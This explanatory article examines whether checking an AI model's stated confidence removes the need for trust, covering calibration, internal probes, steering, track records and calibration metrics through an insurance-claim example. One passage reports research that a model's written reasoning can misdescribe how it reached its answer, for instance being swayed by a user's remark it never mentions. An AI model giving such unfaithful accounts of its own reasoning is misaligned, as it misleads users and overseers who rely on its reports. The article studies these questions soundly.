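# Does verifying an AI system's stated confidence remove the need for trust, or move it to the verifier?

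## What is being checked when a confidence report is verified?

A confidence report is an AI system's statement of how likely its own answer is to be correct, given as a probability or in words. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a confidence report should help readers tell them apart. These reports are easy to produce but hard to assess, so companies, auditors and cryptographers have developed ways to check them. Whether a check removes the user's need to trust anyone depends a good deal on exactly what was checked.

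Suppose a householder's bath has leaked through her ceiling. She gives her home-insurance policy to an AI assistant and asks whether it covers the damage. The assistant says it does, with 92% confidence, and the words "independently verified" appear next to the figure. She has to decide whether to pay a builder today or wait for the insurer.

The storage company Box sells a service that extracts facts from documents and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. In its documentation for *confidence level*, Box advises customers to accept anything scored 0.90 or above. It also warns that even a very high score is not a guarantee, and that a score good enough for tagging files in a library may be too low for reading amounts off an invoice.

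### Where the 92% comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities can be used to calculate a confidence figure. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.86, multiplying them gives 0.84. Long answers would always get low scores this way, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.98 × 0.86, or 0.92. Kim and Kang (2026) used this version in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. It measures how readily the model produces those words, which may differ from the chance that the words are true. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on insurance disputes and declined to treat this measure as confidence.

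Or the company can tell the model to write a confidence figure with its answer. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out. The "92" is then text the model produces in the same way as the rest of the reply. Podolak and Verma (2025) wrote in *Read Your Own Mind* that there is no scientific consensus on what such a number represents.

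The figure may also come from a separate scoring program, which takes the question and the answer and returns a number. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) distinguishes programs that grade the quality of an answer, regardless of which model wrote it, from programs that estimate how likely a particular model is to be right. Only the second kind of score should be written as a percentage. A simpler program asks the model the same question ten times and measures how much the answers agree.

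These methods may not give the householder the same number. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on five small Qwen2.5 models. The confidence figures the models wrote had almost no correlation with agreement among sampled answers or with signals read from inside the model (0.086, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation may be stronger in larger models.

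### Calibration

Here are ten invented answers about what a home policy covers, with the assistant's confidence in each and the eventual outcome.

| Question to the assistant | Stated confidence | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe under the sink | 80% | Yes |
| Bicycle stolen from a locked shed | 80% | Yes |
| Laptop dropped on a train | 80% | No |
| Roof tiles lost in a storm | 80% | Yes |
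| Kitchen fire from a faulty toaster | 80% | Yes |
| Garden fence blown down | 60% | No |
| Damp behind a wardrobe | 60% | Yes |
| Ring lost on holiday | 60% | Yes |
| Neighbour's sofa chewed by the dog | 60% | No |
| Freezer food spoiled in a power cut | 60% | Yes |

Four of the five answers at 80% were correct, and three of the five at 60%. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Had the assistant put 95% beside the first five, it would have been overconfident with exactly the same answers. (Ten answers are far too few to rule out luck: one more mistake in the first group would bring it down to 60%.)

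Calibration is a property of a group of answers. The wrong answer about the laptop does not refute the 80% confidence stated with it, since one in five answers at that level should be wrong. The same applies to the householder's question about her bath. Whether or not her policy covers the leak, that outcome alone cannot show that 92% was the right figure.

### Reliance and trust

The householder relies on the 92% if she acts as though the answer will hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the philosopher Richard Holton's account of reliance, in which a person relies on something by planning around the supposition that it will happen, even if she has doubts.

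Trust is reliance on a person's competence and honesty where one cannot check for oneself. Annette Baier distinguished it from mere reliance on the grounds that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment. If a fault in the assistant's software loses the householder money, she is annoyed, but if the firm behind the "independently verified" claim never ran a test, somebody has wronged her.

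A verifier is whoever or whatever carries out a check, which might be the user, a program, another AI model, or an auditor (a person or organisation that checks a system on behalf of others). The philosophical literature describes a tension between checking and trusting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, a guarantee would leave no need for trust, and beyond some threshold, the more you monitor someone, the less you trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats it as debatable whether someone who monitors that closely still trusts at all.

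### Four claims in one word

"Verified" could stand for any of the following claims about the householder's 92%:

1. The number came from the named system.
2. The system computed it as the company describes.
3. Numbers like it have matched outcomes in the past.
4. That record applies to this case.

Each can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The householder can see a model's name on the page, but not which model answered her. A company could advertise a large model and send her question to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing a model with 70 billion parameters with one that has 8 billion. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for such substitution among unofficial resellers of well-known models. They used fingerprinting, which involves sending queries designed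 to bring out a model's characteristic ways of replying. Of 24 endpoints (the addresses that answer requests) at three resellers, 11 failed the test. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers, so the real model's record would not have been a reliable guide to the answers their customers received. Fingerprints are probabilistic evidence, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend the result to other resellers. The failure rate also probably overstates the risk with an ordinary company, because these resellers operated in a grey market.

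A provider that substitutes another model on only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, calls this kind of substitution "invisible in any single response". Their test collects 200 replies and measures how unlikely each would be from the advertised model. When a substitute answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected an older release of the same model. The auditor also needs a private copy of the advertised model, and many companies don't release their models. The householder can't run this test with one reply and no copy of the model.

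The next thing to check is the computation. The two-token answer above gets a score of 84% if the company multiplies the token probabilities and 92% if it takes their geometric mean, and the page shows only the result. The text before the answer affects the score even more. Across five models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt that preceded it when they read off the token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt asking for a best guess and its probability. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the longer prompt.

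Confidence figures that a model writes are no steadier. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. They had set 0.60 in advance as the lowest acceptable correlation between formats, but the highest correlation between any two was 0.247. Of 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, so a "92" is close to these models' usual reply. In about 27% of the cases where the number was 90 or higher, the model passed when given the choice. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a system that put its chance at 90% had no reason to pass.

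To confirm afterwards how a confidence score was computed, a verifier needs the prompt, the formula and the model version as well as the score. An audit trail is a record of what a system received, did and produced, kept for later examination. Many deployments don't keep one by default. Box, for example, does not save its confidence scores, which exist only in the reply, so customers who want to audit them have to store them themselves. Its documentation gives thresholds for acting on a score but doesn't explain how to compute one.

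Even perfect records of the computation would not show whether the system is right about 92% of the time when it reports 92% confidence. The verifier also needs a track record of past confidence reports and their outcomes, and someone has to decide what counts as right. In the householder's case, the standard could be the insurer's payment, a court's ruling or an ordinary reader's understanding of the policy. The insurance task in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, used crowd workers' opinions of whether a policy covered a claim. A company could match those opinions closely and still mislead a householder whose insurer reads the policy differently.

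Sometimes there is little or no record behind an advertised number. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. The claim was about overall accuracy rather than confidence in a single answer, but a buyer would have used it in much the same way. The FTC's final order barred Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and required it to keep that evidence.

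The Workado case is also relevant to the last of the four claims. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing. If so, a buyer could have inferred very little about its accuracy on blog posts, even from an excellent record on student essays.

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which several models answered each of nine questions about a real Chubb insurance policy ten times. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model of early 2025, averaged 81% accuracy. It was right three times in ten on a question about self-harm and wrong every time on one about an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten his ankle. The average implies that it got the other seven questions right on every attempt. A stated confidence of 81% on each answer would have matched the model's overall accuracy but not its accuracy on any one of the nine questions.

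One of the 138 test items that Purushothama and colleagues drew from real insurance contracts is very close to the householder's case. The policy covers water that escapes from an "internal source". A sculptor fills her upstairs bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4's probability for "covered" exceeded its probability for "not covered" by 0.85, which puts "covered" at about 92.5% if nearly all the probability fell on those two answers. Only 17% of the people surveyed thought the policy covered her. GPT-4's probabilities were badly off here but did fairly well overall, predicting the majority view 83% of the time across all the items, once the researchers had chosen the best cut-off.

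Rewording an item can also change a model's verdict. When the researchers put each of the 138 items in nine equivalent forms, some with negations, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all nine forms for just 5 items. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up in which GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, was fairly consistent under rewording but still agreed poorly with human readers.

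### Three answers

One view is that verification removes the need for trust, because a person who has confirmed a claim no longer relies on anyone's word for it. If the householder could establish all four claims herself, the company's honesty would no longer matter to her.

Another view is that checking only moves trust from whoever produced the number to whoever verified it. A householder who cannot judge the assistant cannot judge the auditor, the test cases or the checking software either, so she depends on other people as much as before.

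Checking may also reduce the need for trust, though some always remains. The householder still depends on other people, but for narrower things, and they would find it harder to deceive her unnoticed.

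## Does a language model's stated confidence describe anything inside it?

A verifier can compare a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, which tests calibration, or with the uncertainty inside the model. Researchers can measure signs of this internal uncertainty. For example, the model may spread probability over several possible tokens, or its answer may change when someone repeats the question. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the internal uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is justified.

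A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being faithful to its internal state. Suppose an insurance assistant gets 80% of its answers right and writes "80%" under every one. Its calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) is zero, but its right and wrong answers get identical scores, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Its token probabilities might be spread almost evenly across possible answers to a question about floods and concentrated on one answer to a question about burst pipes, but the householder would see "80%" both times.

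A report can also be faithful without being calibrated. Suppose insurers have changed what they mean by "escape of water" since the model was trained. The assistant gives the same outdated answer all ten times it is asked, with token probabilities around 95%, and states its confidence as "95%". That number describes the inside of the model well, but half of the model's answers to questions like this may now be wrong.

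A company that had tracked how often the outdated assistant was right could correct its stated confidence by relabelling its 95% as 50%. Relabelling would help little with the assistant that always writes "80%", because that number is the same for every question.

### Comparing reports with internal signals

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of signal in 30 open models. On eight tasks, each model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared that rating with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen answer. When they averaged each signal over whole tasks, the two tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.483. For individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135. The second figure is the relevant one for the householder,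 because she has a single answer to judge.

Instruction-tuned models (raw text predictors given extra training to act as assistants) often reported higher confidence than raw models. Their average calibration error was 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the raw models. Zhang and colleagues don't treat token probabilities as the model's true uncertainty, because these are often miscalibrated too.

Verbal hedges have a similar problem. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it almost never changes. This would be unusual English, but the word would still be informative if the model used it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence containing a hedge, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many did not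 contradict the sentence. They took the average for each hedge as the model's internal confidence when using it.

That average differed from the measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Someone who has learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in an assistant's answers about cars may therefore have to learn it again for answers about home insurance.

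### How a probe reads internal confidence

Researchers can also look at the calculation itself. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that predicts something from those numbers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built one to predict whether a model would get a question right. The procedure goes roughly like this:

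1. Take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one 50 times. The share of correct answers becomes the question's label.
2. Record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer.
3. Fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the labels. If the list held only two numbers, 2 and 1, and their weights were 0.3 and 0.1, the probe would predict 70% accuracy.
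4. Use a second set of questions to choose the probe's settings and to convert its raw output into calibrated probabilities.
5. Test the probe on a third set that played no part in the fitting.

The probe needs labelled answers because nothing in the activations is marked "confidence", so fitting it means finding a pattern that goes with correct answers. The probe also needs to be validated, because with thousands of weights to adjust, it can fit accidents of the training questions. For example, it might learn that short questions are easy and then fail on short questions that are hard. On test questions, Miao and Ungar's probe for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, accounted for at most 55% of the variation in accuracy.

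A probe is therefore another forecaster that needs a track record. Somebody has to choose the questions, decide which answers count as right and have access to the model's activations. For a closed commercial model, only the company or an auditor it lets in has that access. The householder can't build a probe, so she would have to trust whoever did.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about accuracy, but not that the model uses this information for anything. The information may be useful only to the person running the probe, just as an electrocardiogram can show a doctor a heart problem that the patient doesn't feel.

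### Two directions almost at right angles

A probe's weights define a direction in which shifting the activations raises its prediction. Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to predict the confidence figure the model would write, and compared its direction with the accuracy probe's. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, and they report the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

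Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so this result is about what we would expect if the two signals were unrelated. Because a single pair of directions could miss a wider overlap, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. They found average angles of 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets.

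They then linked the two signals by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. They found the direction for stated confidence by using 11 versions of a prompt that pushed the model towards higher or lower figures, then subtracting the average activations for low figures from the average for high ones. Adding this direction raised Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1%. In the full procedure, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem, and a program picks the steering strength that should make the model write that figure.

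| Model | Calibration error before steering (percentage points) | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but their results on the mathematics problems, shown here, range from 3.4 to 10.6 times. The gain is large either way, and it comes from the probe. After steering, the model writes roughly the number the probe gave, so its stated confidence can only be as good as the probe and the labelled questions used to train it.

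Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for a good confidence report, but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Cacioli (2026) found much the same in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and those reports barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Every probe Cacioli tried separated them better. All of these models are small by current standards, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether their result holds in larger ones.

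When Miao and Ungar prompted for only a confidence rating, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they prompted for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt put the rating before the working, so we can't infer much from this result about confidence that a model states after it has reasoned.

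### Readiness to answer

Stated confidence may describe a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Four were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told there would be a second stage. It was then shown its answer and had to choose between giving it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know".

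Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers a model later gave from those it withheld. For the first, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random ratings would score 0.5, and perfect ones 1.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence scored on average 0.16 higher at predicting the later decision than at predicting correctness. Token probabilities, which Kumaran first calibrated on separate questions, showed almost no gap between the two. In the four models without reasoning, token probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to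 Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models, where stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did but helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for token probability.

The rating may still be a rough estimate of correctness, and it may predict the decision better only because the model withholds an answer whenever that estimate is low. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that token probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, what remained of the ratings on a ten-step scale still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

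The remaining part of the rating gives the reader no information about whether the answer is right. This holds even if that part is an error in the model's estimate, which the model also acts on, rather than a different kind of signal.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it answered, before the second-stage prompt appeared. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The directions for withholding and correctness were again almost at right angles. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers, which suggests that this direction influences the decision.

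Stated confidence does describe something inside these models, but it is closer to their readiness to give the answer than to the chance that the answer is right. That doesn't help the householder much, because the assistant has already given her the answer. The ratings still carry some information about correctness, and the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every set of questions.

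### The comparison depends on the prompt

Kumaran uses token probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that token probability depends heavily on the text before the answer. That text can also change whether token probability or stated confidence has the higher AUROC. When Kim and Kang read the token probabilities after a bare question, their average AUROC was 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence on the same answers. When they read them after the prompt that had produced the answers, the average rose to 0.757.

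This change of prompt clearly reversed the comparison in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Changing the prompt moved the difference in calibration error between the two signals by 0.287 on average, while changing the formula for combining token probabilities moved it by only 0.054. A company could therefore honestly report that its model's stated confidence is better calibrated than the internal signal, and a competitor could report the opposite about the same answers.

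This casts only limited doubt on Kumaran's result. Kumaran's models without reasoning chose from listed options, and when Kim and Kang used a multiple-choice format, changing the prompt never reversed which signal ranked answers better. But Kim and Kang's main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of Kumaran's were much larger.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and asked each model only for the probability that the answer was right. On average, the models gave the correct answer 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same figure in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher figure in 22%. Wording had a larger effect. On a set of trivia questions, confidence rose by 0.114 when the standard form of the correct answer replaced another accepted form. When a model had got a question wrong, it also gave its own wrong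 answer slightly more confidence than another model's. If the householder's assistant has misread her policy, asking it to rate its answer again is unlikely to expose the mistake.

### Can training fix the reports?

Developers can train a model to report its confidence more accurately. One method gives each reply a reward of z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, while a wrong answer at 20% loses 0.04. The model earns the most on average by answering correctly where possible and stating its true chance of being right.

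When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. They attribute this to how rarely the model stated low confidence before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies had a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. This training can only reward or penalise figures the model writes, so it had few low figures to work with. The trained model shifted between a few high values until its average confidence was about right. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

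Wang and colleagues add a preliminary training stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each question, they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. They report lower calibration error and better separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, with little change in accuracy.

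Such training can easily go wrong, as an experiment by Cacioli shows. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the answers were correct. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli restored the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774.

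Cacioli presents the second result as exploratory. The retrained model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%, and both figures were still too extreme. Of the answers it rated at 5%, 22.3% were right, and of those it rated at 95%, 77.1% were right. Its accuracy on trivia questions was also 7.5 percentage points lower. Still, stated confidence can carry more information than it usually does.

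This kind of training makes checking easier in one respect, because the user gets a better confidence number without access to the model's activations. But it rewards the model for stating confidence that matches outcomes on the developer's questions, which doesn't necessarily make the number a faithful report of what is inside the model. The user also has to take the developer's word that her own questions are similar enough to the developer's.

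The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In the reasoning models Kumaran tested, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven available comparisons. This may be partly because these models' uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, which makes token probability at the final answer a poor measure of it. The gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness was about as large as in the models without reasoning.

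### Written reasoning as a self-report

A reasoning model's written reasoning is a second kind of self-report. It appears to show how the model reached its answer, and phrases such as "wait, that may be wrong" appear to show where it was unsure. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording matches the model's internal confidence. They split the reasoning into steps and scored each for how decisive it sounded and how confident the model was internally. Another AI model scored the wording, after the researchers had compared its scores with human ratings. They measured internal confidence in three ways, using token probabilities, activations, and how consistently the model produced the same step when restarted ten times from the same point.

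To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared ordinary models with versions of the same models trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B's wording fell from 0.959 to 0.584 after this training, and its text contained more hesitation and self-correction. Its internal confidence fell much less by the token measure, from 0.909 to 0.822, and rose slightly by the activation measure. Prompts that asked for more faithful wording made little difference in the reasoning models.

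More reasoning did not reliably bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence either. Over the course of a solution, the gap between the two narrowed in QwQ-32B and widened slightly in a smaller DeepSeek model.

The three internal measures also gave different results on the same text. Across whole solutions, decisive wording correlated with internal confidence at 0.631 by the token measure and 0.104 by the restarting measure. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal that words could express. If they are right, describing stated confidence as "faithful" is incomplete until the verifier names the measure, and a company could choose the measure that makes its model look best.

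A model's written reasoning may misdescribe how it reached its answer, even when the hedges are well judged. Gani and colleagues cite earlier research which found that written reasoning was often only weakly connected to the process that produced the answer. If the householder writes "I'm fairly sure I'm covered" in her question, her remark could sway the answer while the written reasoning discusses only the policy, and she couldn't tell from the text that this had happened.

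She can still check the reasoning's claims about her policy. If the assistant cites an exclusion for gradual leaks, she can look for that clause and read it, whether or not it helped produce the answer.

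## How much can a track record show?

A company can also check its assistant's confidence reports without looking inside the model, by comparing past reports with what happened afterwards. People test weather forecasters this way, and the method is the same for a chatbot that answers insurance questions.

### Running the check

Suppose the company behind the householder's assistant wants to know whether its figures can be taken at face value. It would go through these steps:

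1. Collect a set of past answers with the confidence stated for each, say 1,000 of them.
2. Find out which answers were correct, for example from the insurers' decisions.
3. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, so one bin holds everything from 90% to 100%.
4. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct.
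5. Average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it.

The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that were correct, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. With invented results for the 1,000 answers, the calculation looks like this:

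| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 85% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 10 | 1.0 |

The ECE is 5.5 percentage points. The assistant was overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. The formula ignores the direction of each gap so that the gaps don't cancel out.

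Errors can still cancel inside a bin. If half the answers in the top bin had a stated confidence of 91% but were right 99% of the time, and the other half had a stated confidence of 99% but were right 91% of the time, average confidence and accuracy would both be 95%, and the bin would show no gap. Narrower bins would expose this, but each would hold fewer answers. The choice of method may not matter much in practice. When Kim and Kang switched from ten bins to three other ways of estimating calibration error, their comparison of stated confidence with token probability changed by at most 0.027.

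### How many answers it takes

Even a perfectly calibrated system will, by luck, be right slightly more or less often in any given test than its stated confidence implies. The usual 95% margin of error for a measured accuracy p on n answers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that got 90 out of 100 answers right, the margin is about 6 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 85% or 95%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, and getting it down to 1 point at the same accuracy takes about 3,500.

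These margins apply to each bin separately. In the table, the top bin has 600 answers and a margin of 2.4 points, so its 5-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bottom bin has a larger gap, but its margin is 8.5 points because it has only 100 answers, so the evidence that the assistant is underconfident there is much weaker.

Small tests also push the ECE upwards, because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as error. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, the measured gap will average about 2.4 points; with ten answers, it will average about 7. A reported ECE of 3 points could come from a perfectly calibrated system or a slightly overconfident one, and the reader can't tell which without knowing how many answers were tested.

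Claims about rare errors need even more data. To support a claim that its assistant is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, at the usual 95% confidence level, a company would need about 3,000 answers without an error. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 0.999ⁿ chance of giving n correct answers in a row, which falls below 5% when n is about 3,000. If there were one error, the company would need about 4,700 answers in total. A perfect score on 300 answers supports only an error rate below 1%.

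For the insurance assistant, this could take a long time because an insurer may need weeks or months to decide a claim. If 20 decisions came in each week, collecting 3,000 would take almost three years. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, so the record would describe a system no longer in use.

The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. If the company wrote 50 questions and had a program reword each one 60 times, it would have 3,000 answers, but they'd be much weaker evidence than 3,000 answers to separate questions. A model that misreads a clause in one question may well get all 60 versions wrong.

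### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose an insurer pays 70% of the 1,000 claims it receives, and two assistants each report their confidence that a claim is covered. The first puts 70% on every claim. The second puts 95% on 600 claims, of which the insurer pays 570, and 32.5% on the other 400, of which it pays 130.

Both assistants are calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But the first one's confidence figures, like those of the assistant that wrote "80%" under every answer, can't distinguish a strong claim from a hopeless one. It can be calibrated just by giving the insurer's overall payout rate for every claim.

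The Brier score separates the two assistants. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is covered and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. The first assistant scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the 700 paid claims and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the 300 refused ones, for an average of 0.21. The second assistant averages about 0.116.

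*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains the difference by splitting the Brier score into the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability is from the frequency observed when the forecaster used it (it squares the gaps, unlike the ECE). The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same probability. Both assistants have a calibration part of zero, so their scores of 0.21 and 0.116 are entirely refinement. The second assistant scores better because it has sorted the claims into two groups that differ in how often the claims are true.

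In Foster and Hart's example, it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another gives 50% every day. Over an even number of days, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who gives 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones, is badly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.0625, which is much better than the second forecaster's 0.25.

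Relabelling would also correct the third forecaster's figures, turning 75% into 100% and 25% into 0%. Relabelling removes all the calibration error on past cases, however little the forecaster knows, so a company that has corrected its assistant's figures using one set of answers needs to test the corrected figures on another.

Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, partly because a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee good calibration by adapting to past outcomes.

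The Brier score has its own weakness, because it depends on how hard the questions are. If each day's rain were decided by the toss of a fair coin, no forecaster could expect to beat 0.25. And if an insurer paid 95% of its claims, an assistant that always gave 95% would score 0.0475, much better than the 0.116 of the assistant that can tell good claims from bad. A buyer can use Brier scores to choose between two assistants only if both answered the same questions.

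### What an average can hide

Suppose the insurance assistant gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy overall. Of those questions, 800 were about theft and fire, where it got 95% right (760), and 200 were about water damage, where it got 70% right (140). The householder with the leaking bath gets a confidence figure that is 20 points too high for questions like hers.

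*Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) points out that calibration is a guarantee about averages, and that calibrated predictions may have little to do with the actual frequencies in particular subgroups. This can also be unfair. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. In one poor community, the lender's program gives everyone the community's average chance of repaying. Its predictions are calibrated for that community, but the members who could afford a loan don't get one. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls this "algorithmic stereotyping".

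Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as a remedy. The verifier chooses a set of groups, which may overlap, and the predictions must be calibrated within each one. For the insurance assistant, the groups might be water damage, rented homes, policies from one insurer, and water damage in rented homes. A program looks for a group whose stated figures are off, shifts them towards the observed frequency, and repeats this until no group is off by more than a set tolerance. It has to make several passes because correcting the figures for water damage also changes the figures for rented homes.

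They also prove that the correction doesn't make the predictions less accurate overall, and that the number of past cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million therefore roughly doubles the amount of data guaranteed to be enough. Computing time is more of a problem because, in their basic method, it rises in proportion to the number of groups.

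The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that multicalibration may miss groups that nobody chose beforehand, and proposes finding more groups from the way the model represents its cases. A person or a program has to identify a group such as "baths on upper floors" before anyone can protect the people in it.

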